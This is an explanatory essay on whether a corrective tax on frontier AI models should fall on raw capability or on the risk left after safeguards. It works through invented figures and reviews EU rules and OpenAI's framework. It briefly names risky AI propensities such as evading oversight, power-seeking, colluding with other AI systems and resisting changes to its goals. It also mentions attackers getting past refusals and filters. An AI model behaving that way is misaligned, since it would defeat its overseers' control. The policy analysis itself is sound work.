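# Taxing an AI model's dangerous capabilities or the risk left after safeguards

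## The two possible bases for the levy

A corrective tax makes a producer pay for the harm its activity causes others. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that markets go wrong when prices leave out damage to third parties. One of his examples was industrial smoke. A factory owner pays for coal and wages but not for the dirty air the neighbours put up with, so the factory makes more smoke than it would if the owner had to pay for the damage too. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, extend the argument to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The companies collect the gains from a more powerful model, while the losses from a cyberattack or a catastrophe would fall mainly on other people.

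A tax's base is the quantity it falls on, and its rate is the charge per unit. For a factory's smoke, the base might be tonnes of soot, and the right rate is then the damage that one more tonne does. If that damage is $30 (an invented figure), a tax of $30 a tonne makes the factory's owner face the full cost of the smoke. The base matters as much as the rate, because people cut back on whatever is taxed. If the tax falls on floor space instead, the owner may well build a smaller factory that emits just as much smoke.

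A government could tax dangerous AI models on either of two bases. It could charge developers for what a model can do once someone has removed its safeguards, or for the harm still expected with those safeguards in place, given who may use the model and how it tends to behave. Both levies are hypothetical. The AI taxes under discussion in late 2026 mostly fall on data centres, chips, tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), revenue or profits. But the choice of base matters for any levy aimed at severe harm, because the developer of a well-guarded model could owe a great deal under the first and very little under the second.

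### Raw capability, raw hazard and residual risk

Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs water plants and write working attacks that exploit those flaws. Its developer has trained it to refuse requests to do this, filters its answers, and lets only vetted security firms use the full version.

The model's raw capability is what it can do that could cause severe harm. Testers measure it by removing the safeguards and making a serious effort to draw the ability out. Here they would switch off the filter, train away the refusals, give the model good tools, and see how many plants' software it can break into and how fast. The result describes the model's skill, not the amount of harm it would cause.

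Raw hazard is the expected harm to others if a model with a given raw capability were available without safeguards. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. To estimate raw hazard from a test score, an assessor needs facts from outside the model, such as how many people would want to attack a town's water supply, how quickly the plants repair their software, and how much harm a week without clean water would do.

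Residual risk is the expected harm to others that remains after the assessor accounts for the safeguards, the access restrictions and the model's own tendencies. In the example, it includes the risk from an attacker who finds a wording that gets past the refusals and the filter, a vetted firm with a dishonest employee, and a thief who copies the model and runs it elsewhere. It also includes the chance that the model does something harmful nobody asked for.

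If the base is expected harm in dollars, the corrective rate is simple in theory, at one dollar of tax per dollar of expected harm. A levy on raw capability has no natural rate, so someone has to write a schedule that converts test scores into dollars. A sensible schedule would be an estimate of raw hazard, so the practical choice is between taxing raw hazard, estimated from capability, and taxing residual risk.

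On Pigou's reasoning, residual risk is the better basis for the levy because it is the harm that other people actually face. A charge on raw hazard would make the careful developer in the example pay for attacks that its filter has already stopped. However, Faivre and Cen report the standard warnings that corrective taxes work badly when the social cost is hard to estimate and when the state cannot take account of all the variables that affect expected harm. Residual risk has more of those variables than raw hazard does, since each safeguard adds at least one. Raw hazard is also hard to estimate. For catastrophic risks from AI, Faivre and Cen call capability, probability and expected harm "inherently speculative".

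They also argue that a tax should fall early, close to production, when the harm is hard to undo, and they give the unrestricted availability of powerful models without guardrails as an example. This argument is a better guide to when to charge the tax than to what to charge for. Both bases are forecasts, and a government could collect on either before release.

### What lies between capability and harm

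A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from a model less likely or less severe, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring, or protection of the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model). An access restriction is a safeguard that limits who may use the model or which functions they may use. Propensity is how often a model tends to behave in a certain way, as distinct from whether it can. How dangerous a model is also depends on the setting in which it runs, including the tools it can reach and the people and systems around it.

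European regulators have already had to sort these things out. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting those duties, contains three lists of what can give rise to severe risk. (The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.)

The first list has fourteen capabilities, including offensive hacking, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, evading human oversight and automating AI research. The second has ten propensities. Some are alarming, such as lawlessness, power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems, and others are everyday faults, such as unreliability and a tendency to make things up. The third has thirteen "affordances" and other sources of risk. These are varied, and include access to tools and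 computing power, the developer's release strategy and the number of malicious people who might want to misuse the model.

The same behaviour can fall under more than one category. The ability to manipulate or deceive is listed as a capability, and the tendency to do so as a propensity. Similarly, the ability to use tools is a capability, and access to them is an affordance. A model that could drain a bank account is less worrying if it has no tendency to do so, and less worrying still if it also has no connection to a bank.

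The list of affordances needs to be split up for a levy, because it mixes things the developer controls with things it cannot change. The table sorts entries from the Code by whether they would affect the levy under each basis.

| What stands between capability and harm | Entries in the Code | Affects raw hazard? | Affects residual risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | Misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, harmful resistance to changes in its goals | No | Yes |
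| Safeguards | How easily attackers can remove guardrails or steal the model, level of human oversight | No | Yes |
| Access | Release and distribution strategy | No | Yes |
| Tools and computing power | Access to other AI systems, to computing power, to physical infrastructure | Yes, at the level an attacker could supply | Yes, at the level users of the released model have |
| The world outside | Number, skill and motivation of malicious actors, vulnerability of what they might attack | Yes | Yes |

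The bottom row implies that even a levy on raw hazard would depend partly on things outside the model. If all the water plants in the example repaired their software next year, the developer's bill should fall even though the model had not changed.

### How EU law uses both ideas

The AI Act contains no levy, but it draws the same distinction, and it uses each side of it for a different decision.

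Whether a developer has the extra duties depends on its model's capabilities. A model counts as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

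Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer over the threshold may contest the classification by showing that its model is less capable than presumed. The burden of proof is on the developer, which can use evidence such as benchmark results, the number of parameters and the training methods. Mitigations, whether planned or already in place, are "not suitable grounds" for leaving a model out of the class. In the Commission's view, such a model still poses systemic risks, and the developer can count its mitigations later, towards the separate duty to reduce those risks. The water-plant developer would therefore stay in the class no matter how good its filter was.

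This is the Commission's reading, and the guidelines do not bind developers or courts. Under the Act, a developer can argue that a model presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics", and the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say, could conceivably interpret "characteristics" more broadly than the Commission does. The Commission's reading does have a basis in the text, since the Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

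The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, covers later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, a ban on apps that generate intimate images of people without consent, and relief for mid-sized companies. It doesn't mention any change to how general-purpose models are classed as posing systemic risk. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing last updated in October 2026, still describes the law as regulating AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

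The decision to release a model, by contrast, depends on the risk left after safeguards, so the filter counts. Developers who sign the Code commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk, putting mitigations in place so that the risk meets them, and deciding on that basis whether to go ahead with development, sale or use. The Code also requires measurement of both capabilities and safeguards. Evaluators must get suitable access to the version of the model with the fewest protections, and developers must test the protections against attacks, more thoroughly the more their case for release depends on them.

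A tax authority could borrow a good deal from this, but it would still have to define its own tax base. Classification gives a model that barely qualifies the same label as one that far exceeds the requirements. It also relies on training compute, which the European Commission itself calls "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were about to cross a threshold dating from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The acceptance test gives only a yes or a no, and the developer writes and applies the criteria itself before reporting to the AI Office. A levy based on that test would let the taxpayer define the unit of account, which few tax offices would accept.

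### OpenAI's two scores

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came closer to comparing the two quantities. It committed the company to running the same evaluations on versions of each model from before and after mitigation. It scored four areas (cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy) as low, medium, high or critical. For known biological and chemical threats, "medium" meant that the model gave meaningful help to experts, and "high" meant that it gave such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course.

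For the score before mitigation, testers were to look for the worst known case, using versions of the model that they had trained for the misuse in question and left without protections. That score set the level of security around the model. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after mitigation was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or below.

In one of the framework's hypothetical scenarios, a newly trained model reaches "high" in persuasion. OpenAI adds mitigations, tests the model again, finds "medium", and releases it. The tighter security against theft stays in place because the score before mitigation is still "high". A levy based on that score would have taxed the model as high, while a levy based on the score after mitigation would have taxed it as medium.

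The scores would still have made a poor tax base. They are grades, and the difference between high and medium is not measured in dollars or lives. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative. It also counted limiting deployment to trusted parties as a possible mitigation, but a model scores the same whoever its customers are. Rerunning the evaluations therefore could not measure the effect of such a limit, and someone had to estimate it by judgement.

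OpenAI (2025) still described the rule on scores after mitigation as current in February of that year, but the company then dropped the paired scores. Under the next version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may release a model that crosses a "high" capability threshold only when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group reads one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, and then "assesses residual risk". OpenAI still considers both capabilities and residual risk, but it no longer tries to put them on a common scale, which a levy with a choice of base would need.

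### What AI taxes fall on in late 2026

AI taxation has moved from academic papers to legislation, and Faivre and Cen list several American examples. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

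*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, October 2026) is the widest catalogue of AI tax options. Ten of the 34 options fall on data centres, for example through their property, electricity, water or emissions. Two fall on chips and other computer equipment, three on data, and ten on AI companies and their products, including taxes on revenue, tokens and windfall profits. Four fall on automation, and the remaining five are general reforms such as higher taxes on capital gains. None of the 34 uses a model's capability or assessed risk as the tax base.

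That is not very surprising, because most of these taxes are meant to raise revenue, spread the gains from AI more widely, or make data centres pay for the strain they put on local power and water. Even when a tax is meant to correct a harm, the harm is usually one that can be metered. None of these bases closely tracks how dangerous a model is. A token tax charges the same for a thousand tokens of recipes as for a thousand tokens of attack code. A tax on profits would currently miss some of the most capable developers. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

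In the wider debate, the closest proposal to a capability levy is a tax on compute, one of several options in the academic work that Faivre and Cen review. It would tax roughly the quantity that EU law uses to presume high-impact capabilities, and it would have the same weakness as that threshold, because a developer who learned to build the same dangerous model with half the computation would pay half the tax. The closest proposal to a levy on residual risk is only a partial one, the credits that Faivre and Cen mention for firms that meet safety benchmarks. These would use some measure of safety to reduce a tax on something else.

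## What each base leads a developer to do

A levy on expected harm would affect whether a developer builds a dangerous AI model and how well the developer guards it. Simple algebra shows how the two tax bases affect these decisions differently.

Let H be a model's raw hazard, in dollars of expected harm a year. The developer can spend c a year on safeguards, which remove a share e of that harm. The residual risk is then

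R = H(1 − e)

Better safeguards cost more, so c rises with e. Suppose the model would earn V a year before the developer pays for safeguards or tax, and that the tax rate is t. Its yearly profit is

- V − c − tH under a levy on raw hazard
- V − c − tH(1 − e) under a levy on residual risk

The raw levy does not depend on e, so safeguards only add to a developer's costs, and a developer that cares only about profit will buy none. The residual levy falls as e rises, so the developer keeps improving its safeguards until the next improvement would cost more than it saves in tax. At a rate of 1, the tax saved equals the harm prevented, so the developer stops where society would want it to.

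Both levies reward a developer for making the model itself less dangerous, for instance by teaching it less about the control systems of water plants. The reward is bigger under the raw base, where cutting H by $1 million saves the developer $1 million in tax at a rate of 1. Under the residual base, the same cut saves $100,000 if safeguards remove nine-tenths of the harm. The smaller figure is the right one if the safeguards work as assessed, since they would have stopped the other $900,000 of harm anyway.

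The algebra treats the developer's earnings as the whole benefit of the model, although users often gain more than they pay. It also assumes that the assessor knows H and e, and much of the case for the raw base comes from dropping that assumption.

### The same choice in numbers

In an example with invented figures, the water-plant model has a raw hazard of $200 million a year. The developer can leave it unguarded or add basic or strong safeguards. Basic safeguards cost $10 million a year and leave $80 million of expected harm. Strong ones cost $40 million and leave $20 million. Strong safeguards are the best choice for society, because moving up from basic ones costs another $30 million and prevents another $60 million of harm.

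The table shows the results at a tax rate of 1 for a model that earns $150 million a year and for one that earns $250 million.

| Earnings | Safeguards | Net value to society | Profit, raw base | Profit, residual base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150m | None | −$50m | −$50m | −$50m |
| $150m | Basic | $60m | −$60m | $60m |
| $150m | Strong | $90m | −$90m | $90m |
| $250m | None | $50m | $50m | $50m |
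| $250m | Basic | $160m | $40m | $160m |
| $250m | Strong | $190m | $10m | $190m |

Under the raw base, the developer doesn't build a model that would earn $150 million, because it would lose money with or without safeguards. Yet with strong safeguards, that model would be worth $90 million a year to society. If the model would earn $250 million, the developer builds it without safeguards, because that is the most profitable of the three options. It pays $200 million in tax, and the model does $200 million of expected harm. Society gains $50 million a year instead of the $190 million it would gain with strong safeguards. Under the residual base, the developer chooses strong safeguards in both cases and pays $20 million in tax.

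The raw base is still better than no levy. An untaxed developer would build both models unguarded, and the one that earns $150 million would cost society $50 million a year, a loss the raw levy prevents.

Lowering the tax to 30 cents per dollar of raw hazard would not fix the raw base. The bill would be $60 million, the combined cost to society of a well-guarded model's safeguards and remaining harm. The developer would then build both models, but still without safeguards, and the cheaper one would again do more harm than good. A tax that doesn't depend on safeguards has to be high enough to cover the harm from an unguarded model.

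"No safeguards" is too strong a prediction, because some customers will pay for them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a market in which an AI provider's business customers bear costs when its model is unsafe, so the provider can charge them more for a safer one. If customers in the example would pay an extra $15 million a year for basic safeguards, the developer would add them under either base. But the analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, which customers have the least reason to pay to reduce. A bank that licenses the model, for example, has little reason to pay for safeguards that protect a waterworks it does not own.

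### Care and activity

Economists studying accidents reached much the same result decades ago. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguished how much care people take when they do something dangerous from how often they do it. A driver decides how carefully to drive and how far. Under a negligence rule, a driver who takes proper care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so he has no reason to consider the danger to pedestrians when he decides whether to go out, and he may go for a drive "on a mere whim". Under strict liability, he pays for every accident he causes, so he has a reason to drive carefully and to drive less. Similarly, if careful taxi firms owe nothing for accidents under a negligence rule, their fares don't include the cost of accidents and people take too many taxis.

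A developer's care consists of its safeguards, and its activity is how many dangerous models it builds and how dangerous they are. A levy on raw hazard resembles a charge per mile that is the same for careful and reckless drivers, which leads people to drive less but not more carefully. A levy on residual risk resembles strict liability, except that the government collects the expected cost before any accident happens.

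In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2010) models a tax that cannot take account of precautions. One of his examples is a tax on the oil that tankers carry. A tanker's owner can train the crew, install sonar or hire a pilot boat, but none of this changes the tax, so owners in his model take no precautions. The best available tax equals the expected harm per unit of oil shipped without precautions. It leads owners to ship the right amount of oil given that they take none.

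The tax on dangerous capabilities does the same in the example. It stops the model that would not be worth having without safeguards and allows the one that would be. Both decisions would be correct if there were no safeguards.

Either levy would leave potential victims with a reason to protect themselves. Under strict liability, people who expect full compensation have little incentive to avoid accidents. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) notes that this problem disappears if injurers pay the state and victims bear their own losses. A water company that expected no compensation from the levy would still want to repair its software.

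### Taxing output instead of emissions

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) explicitly covers only raising revenue and leaves aside taxes meant to make developers pay for existential risk. The closest evidence on taxing the right or wrong base comes from pollution.

*A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax...* (Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf, 2001) distinguishes two effects of a tax on emissions. The tax raises the product's price, so people buy less of it (the output effect), and it gives the factory a reason to make each unit more cleanly, perhaps by changing fuel or fitting a scrubber (the substitution effect). A tax on output lacks the substitution effect. For example, a petrol tax encourages people to drive less but gives them no reason to fit equipment that cleans the exhaust. Some European taxes on industrial waste water assumed one rate of pollution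 per unit of output for a whole industry, so a firm that cleaned up its own waste paid the same tax as before.

Fullerton and his co-authors estimated how much this matters, using a simplified economy with one clean good and one dirty one. When neither output nor emissions was already taxed, introducing a small emissions tax raised welfare by more than twice as much as a small output tax. They admit they have little evidence for some of their inputs, and they leave out the cost of measuring emissions, so their estimate doesn't justify assuming the same factor of two for AI.

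The reason for the gap does carry over. The gap widened as it became easier for the factory to replace emissions with something else. For AI, the raw base therefore does worst when safeguards are cheap and effective. In the example, $40 million of safeguards prevents $180 million of harm, so ignoring them is expensive. If no safeguard worked, e would be zero and the two bases would be identical. In a case of this kind, Fullerton and colleagues count a tax on the carbon in fuel as a tax on carbon dioxide emissions, because scrubbing the carbon out was too costly to be practical, so whatever was in the fuel would reach the air.

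They also find that once a government taxes emissions at the best rate, the best extra tax on output is zero. By the same logic, adding a raw charge to a correct residual charge would charge the developer twice for the same harm. Anyone who wants both charges needs to identify a harm that the residual charge leaves out.

At least one proposal for AI would divide costs on something close to a raw base. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one company caused a catastrophe and could not pay the full cost, the rest of the industry would cover the remainder, each company in proportion to its riskiness. Friedman suggests approximating riskiness from inputs such as computing power, the number of parameters and revenue from AI products. He wants safer firms to pay less, but none of those three numbers falls when a company improves its filters. A company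 could reduce its share by training a smaller model or selling less, so the shared liability would produce only the output effect. Each company would still be liable for catastrophes it caused itself, up to the limit of what it could pay.

### If the law already requires safeguards

A defender of the raw base can answer that a tax can work alongside regulation. EU law already obliges developers of the most advanced models to reduce severe risks. If the law made strong safeguards compulsory, the developer in the example could not leave its model unguarded. The tax would then only have to discourage dangerous activity, which a tax on raw hazard does.

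A raw levy discourages far too much development. In Shavell's 2005 account, when everyone takes the required care, they still ignore the harm that occurs despite it, which is $20 million in the example, not $200 million. With strong safeguards compulsory, the model is worth having if it earns more than $60 million a year, enough to cover the safeguards and the remaining harm. With no levy, the developer would build it if it earned more than $40 million, so some models that are not worth having would go ahead. A residual levy raises the developer's threshold to $60 million, while a raw levy raises it to $240 million, and society again loses the model that earns $150 million.

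The government could cut the raw rate to 10 cents on the dollar, a simple change that would work and would make the bill exactly $20 million. But the 10 percent is an estimate of the harm that strong safeguards let through, so the levy would become a tax on residual risk with one standard value of e for every developer. As with the European waste-water taxes, nobody would gain by doing better than the standard.

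That weakness matters most for precautions that are hard to write into a rule. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A developer's equivalent might be how quickly its staff act when the monitoring system flags a suspicious customer at night. A law can require a monitoring system much more easily than it can require alert staff. An assessor who looked at what happened to flagged accounts could reward that alertness.

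### Judging safeguards that are hard to observe

An assessor may not be able to see a developer's safeguards. Shavell's tanker tax does not depend on the owner's precautions, because they may be costly to verify and the owner may choose them after paying the tax. Both reasons could apply to AI. For example, a developer might pass a test of its filters in March, then loosen them in June because customers were complaining about refusals.

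The raw base also needs less checking. Fullerton and colleagues point out that a government taxing output can estimate the pollution per unit once and then count units, whereas a government taxing emissions has to keep measuring them. Similarly, an assessor could estimate a model's raw hazard at release and revise the estimate when the outside world or the known ways of using the model changed. An estimate of residual risk would need those revisions too, plus another each time someone found a new way around the filters.

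Schmutzler and Goulder (1997), in *The choice between emission taxes and output taxes under imperfect monitoring*, asked when difficulties like these justify taxing output instead of emissions. They found that monitoring must be expensive enough and that firms must have few enough ways of cutting emissions other than producing less, though the result also depends on consumers' and society's preferences. Monitoring may well be expensive for AI, but the example doesn't meet the second condition, because its developer can remove nine-tenths of the harm without giving up the model. The argument for the raw base would be stronger if real safeguards removed much less of the harm.

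The assessor also doesn't have to detect all the harm that safeguards prevent. Suppose testers can confirm only that the strong safeguards remove 60 percent of the harm, the same as the basic ones. Strong safeguards would then earn no extra tax relief, so the developer would choose the basic ones. Society would get $60 million a year from the model that earns $150 million, and $160 million from the one that earns $250 million. It would get $90 million and $190 million with perfect information, but nothing and $50 million under the raw base. Giving credit for only part of the harm prevented is therefore much better than giving none, provided that the assessor's errors are underestimates. An assessor who gave credit for harm that the safeguards did not prevent would be rewarding cosmetic safeguards.

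Sweden's charge on nitrogen oxides from large heat and power plants deals with a similar problem. Plants with measuring equipment pay for what they emit, while those without it pay for an assumed amount higher than the typical plant's real emissions, which gives their owners a reason to buy the equipment. An AI levy could put the burden of proof on developers in the same way, by starting from raw hazard and giving discounts for any reduction in risk they could demonstrate. *Imperfect observability of emissions and second-best emission and output taxes*, a theoretical paper, also includes emissions in the tax when a government can discover them only through costly monitoring, but finds that the effective tax on them should then be lower than the full damage they do.

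Shavell prefers to use liability, rather than a tax, to encourage precautions. A court that makes a company pay for the harm it caused does not need to know how careful the company was, because the prospect of paying already gives the company enough reason to be careful. In his 2010 model, liability should therefore apply in full, and the tax should cover only the harm for which nobody would sue.

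Liability is harder to recommend for AI catastrophes. As Friedman notes, one estimate puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion, and no AI company could pay that much. A company that can pay for only a small part of the damage has too little reason to prevent the rest. A tax on expected harm avoids this problem, since a company can often afford the expected cost of a disaster even if it could not afford the disaster itself. If the chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe were one in 100,000 a year (an invented figure), the tax would be $160 million a year. But a tax gives up the great advantage of liability, that courts don't have to judge precautions beforehand. When the possible damage exceeds what a company can pay, somebody has to assess its safeguards in advance or accept that the tax will not reward them.

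### Safeguards that fail together

Safeguards may also look more dependable than they are because a single cause can defeat all of them. A new attack might get past a model's refusals and its filters at once, or past several companies' filters in the same week. A defender of the raw base could say that H is the figure to trust, since it reflects what happens when every safeguard fails.

The raw figure of $200 million is correct for the case where the safeguards fail completely, but a corrective tax should charge for the average over all cases. Suppose the strong safeguards have a 10 percent chance of failing completely in any year (again an invented figure) and otherwise leave $20 million of expected harm, as before. The residual risk is then nine-tenths of $20 million plus one-tenth of $200 million, or $38 million. The bill nearly doubles, which is a good reason to take common failures seriously,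 but it is still less than a fifth of the raw charge. If the basic safeguards are just as likely to fail completely, the strong ones remain the cheapest choice for the developer and the best for society.

Failures at several companies at once could do more damage than the same failures spread over several years, because repair crews and hospitals can handle only so much at a time. That would justify a higher estimate of the harm from each failure, but not a tax set as though every safeguard had already failed.

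### Spurring rivals

The argument about competition is the hardest to answer because it concerns a harm that residual risk does not include. When a developer releases a more capable model, its rivals see what is possible and what they stand to lose, and they hurry to catch up. Their models may have worse safeguards, and no filter on the developer's own model reduces that risk. So perhaps the levy should charge for capability whether or not the developer has safeguarded it.

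Some evidence suggests that companies respond to each other like this. Friedman argues that the rewards for being first are so large that safety work becomes a competitive liability, and he quotes Elon Musk, who said he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not." The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives its main finding, but the race was short and artificial, and the players' unsafe choices put only themselves at risk. The effects of race position and of the opponent's behaviour also came from exploratory analysis.

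Gan (2026) models the race in more detail in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three companies start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at one company would destroy what all three stand to gain. Each company wants the prize for arriving first and counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. When they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits how much of their computing power goes into capability research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent.

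Safety work alone lowers the chance of catastrophe much less, to 53.6 percent if every company has to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety research, up from 5 percent. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations, not estimates. Still, a levy that got developers to add safeguards without slowing them down would have a similar limitation. Gan makes a related criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary commitments that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in his model each company still gains just as much from going faster.

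A residual levy would do somewhat better than that, since it does charge for the danger that remains. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models a race between two firms, finds that firms can more easily agree to slow down if they bear any of the losses that a disaster would impose on society. But a company with strong safeguards might pay very little, and the prize for winning could be enormous. In Gan's baseline, competition for the prize accounts for about 65 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, averaging over the two orders in which he removes the causes. Making each company count the full danger to the industry would deal only with the rest. (A tax could go further than this by counting the losses of everyone outside the industry, which Gan leaves out.)

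There is a good case for charging developers when they push the frontier forward, but raw hazard is a poor measure of how far they push it. Two models might each have a raw hazard of $200 million, meaning the harm they could do without safeguards. One arrives a year before any rival has anything like it, and the other arrives when five competitors already sell the same abilities. Only the early one gives anyone a reason to hurry, but a tax on raw hazard charges both the same.

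A separate charge on the advance would fit the harm better. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the danger of keeping a model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, which depends on how far the frontier moves. Models in use could be taxed on their residual risk, and the separate charge could be based on how far a new model surpasses existing ones. That charge could also cover the effect on rivals.

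Even then, there would be some case for rewarding safety work, because in both of Gan's models, knowledge from safety research lowers both kinds of danger for every later AI model. But he points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes, so a tax office would not know how much credit to give.

The charge would also have to apply to all the leading developers. In Gan's race, when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down by less. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals do. A national levy could cover every developer selling in one country and still miss the foreign competitor those developers worry about most.

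Suppose the water-plant model adds $30 million a year of expected harm by spurring rivals (an invented figure). With strong safeguards, the developer should pay $50 million: $20 million for its own model's residual risk and $30 million for the effect on rivals. The model that earns $150 million is still worth building, but a raw levy of $200 million still stops it. If the effect on rivals came to more than $90 million, that model would no longer be worth building. The developer would still build it under a residual levy alone, so the raw levy would give the right result.

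The raw levy would still lead to the wrong decision about the more profitable model. If the effect on rivals were $100 million, the developer of the model that earns $250 million would pay the $200 million levy and build it without safeguards, at a net cost to society of $50 million a year. With a residual levy and a separate $100 million charge, the developer would build it with strong safeguards, and society would gain $90 million.

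## Calculating the risk left after safeguards and access limits

The levies compared so far depend on two numbers, a model's raw hazard (H) and the share of it that safeguards remove (e), and the examples took both as known. A tax office would have to work them out. For harm done by people who misuse a model, it could build both from four estimates:

- N, the number of attempts a year to cause a particular kind of harm
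- u, how much the unprotected model raises each attempt's chance of success
- e, the share of that gain that the safeguards take away
- D, the harm done by one successful attempt

Raw hazard is then N × u × D, and residual risk is N × u × (1 − e) × D.

### One case, step by step

The figures in this case are invented. They reproduce the water-plant model's raw hazard of $200 million a year and its residual risk of $20 million with strong safeguards.

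The assessor first picks a specific scenario, because "hacking" is too broad to price. Suppose 40 groups a year try to shut down a town's water treatment for a week. One attempt in 100 would succeed without the model, and 6 in 100 would succeed with the model and no safeguards, so u is 5 percentage points. Each success costs $100 million in illness, lost business and repairs.

The $200 million is 40 × 0.05 × $100 million. The attacks that would have succeeded anyway do another $40 million of damage, which the developer doesn't owe. If the safeguards together remove nine-tenths of the increase in the success rate, the rate drops from 6 in 100 to 1.5 in 100, and the residual risk is 40 × 0.005 × $100 million, or $20 million. A full assessment would repeat this calculation for every other serious scenario and add up the results.

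The table changes the number of attempts and the effect of the safeguards, and leaves the other two estimates alone.

| Attempts a year | Raw hazard | Residual risk if safeguards remove 80% | Residual risk if they remove 90% | Residual risk if they remove 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $50m | $10m | $5m | $2.5m |
| 40 | $200m | $40m | $20m | $10m |
| 160 | $800m | $160m | $80m | $40m |

If the estimated number of attempts is off by a factor of four, both tax bills are off by the same factor. A mistake about the safeguards' effectiveness changes only the residual-risk bill, and it matters more the better the safeguards are. For example, rating them 95 percent effective instead of 90 percent halves that bill. The highest residual-risk figure in the table is 64 times the lowest, while the highest raw-hazard figure is 16 times the lowest.

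So the raw base is steadier, but it is still uncertain. Nobody knows how many people would like to poison a town, and the worst harms have very few past cases to count. Developers see some misuse on their own systems. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* tries to measure how much AI added to the harm attackers did, based on the speed, scale and depth of their operations. Such evidence could support estimates for ordinary cybercrime, though it covers only the attackers Anthropic noticed. It is much less useful for estimating the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

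The simple formula also treats the number of attempts as fixed. If news of an unguarded model drew in 20 more groups, there would be 60 attempts. With 6 in 100 succeeding, they would do $360 million of harm. Subtracting the $40 million of harm that would have happened anyway would leave a raw hazard of $320 million instead of $200 million.

### Safeguards as lost time

Safeguards seldom make a dangerous answer impossible to get. More often they cost the attacker time, and some attackers give up. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, built a calculation on this idea for a hypothetical developer. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting.)

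Their attackers are novices, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt means more than two weeks of work. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year (a), the damage from a success (D), how long novices are willing to keep trying, and how the chance of success grows with the time they put in. Expected harm a year is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how many attackers persist for that long. The integral is the average chance of success. The developer calculates R for a world without its model, for the unprotected model and for the guarded model. Raw hazard for this scenario is the second result minus the first, and residual risk is the third minus the first.

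Testers supply the missing piece by trying to get harmful requests past the safeguards and recording how long it takes them. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with the unprotected model. With the guarded one they take E(r) days more. Clymer and colleagues assume that the attacker ends up equally well informed either way, so

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

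Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker makes 10 requests a day and that every 10 requests take him another day and a half of finding ways round the safeguards. Ten requests then take two and a half days instead of one, so 30 days with the guarded model get him only as far as 12 days with the unprotected one. If he was willing to spend only 30 days, his chance of success falls to what it would be after 12 days with the unprotected model.

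The method makes the strong assumptions that the model affects risk only by saving time, that attackers ask a guarded model the same questions in the same order, and that each attempt is independent of the others. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false but say that a developer can make them all conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. That is suitable for showing that the risk stays below a threshold, which is their purpose, but much less suitable for setting a tax on expected harm. If an assessor raised each of the four factors in the simple formula by half, the bill would be about five times what it should be.

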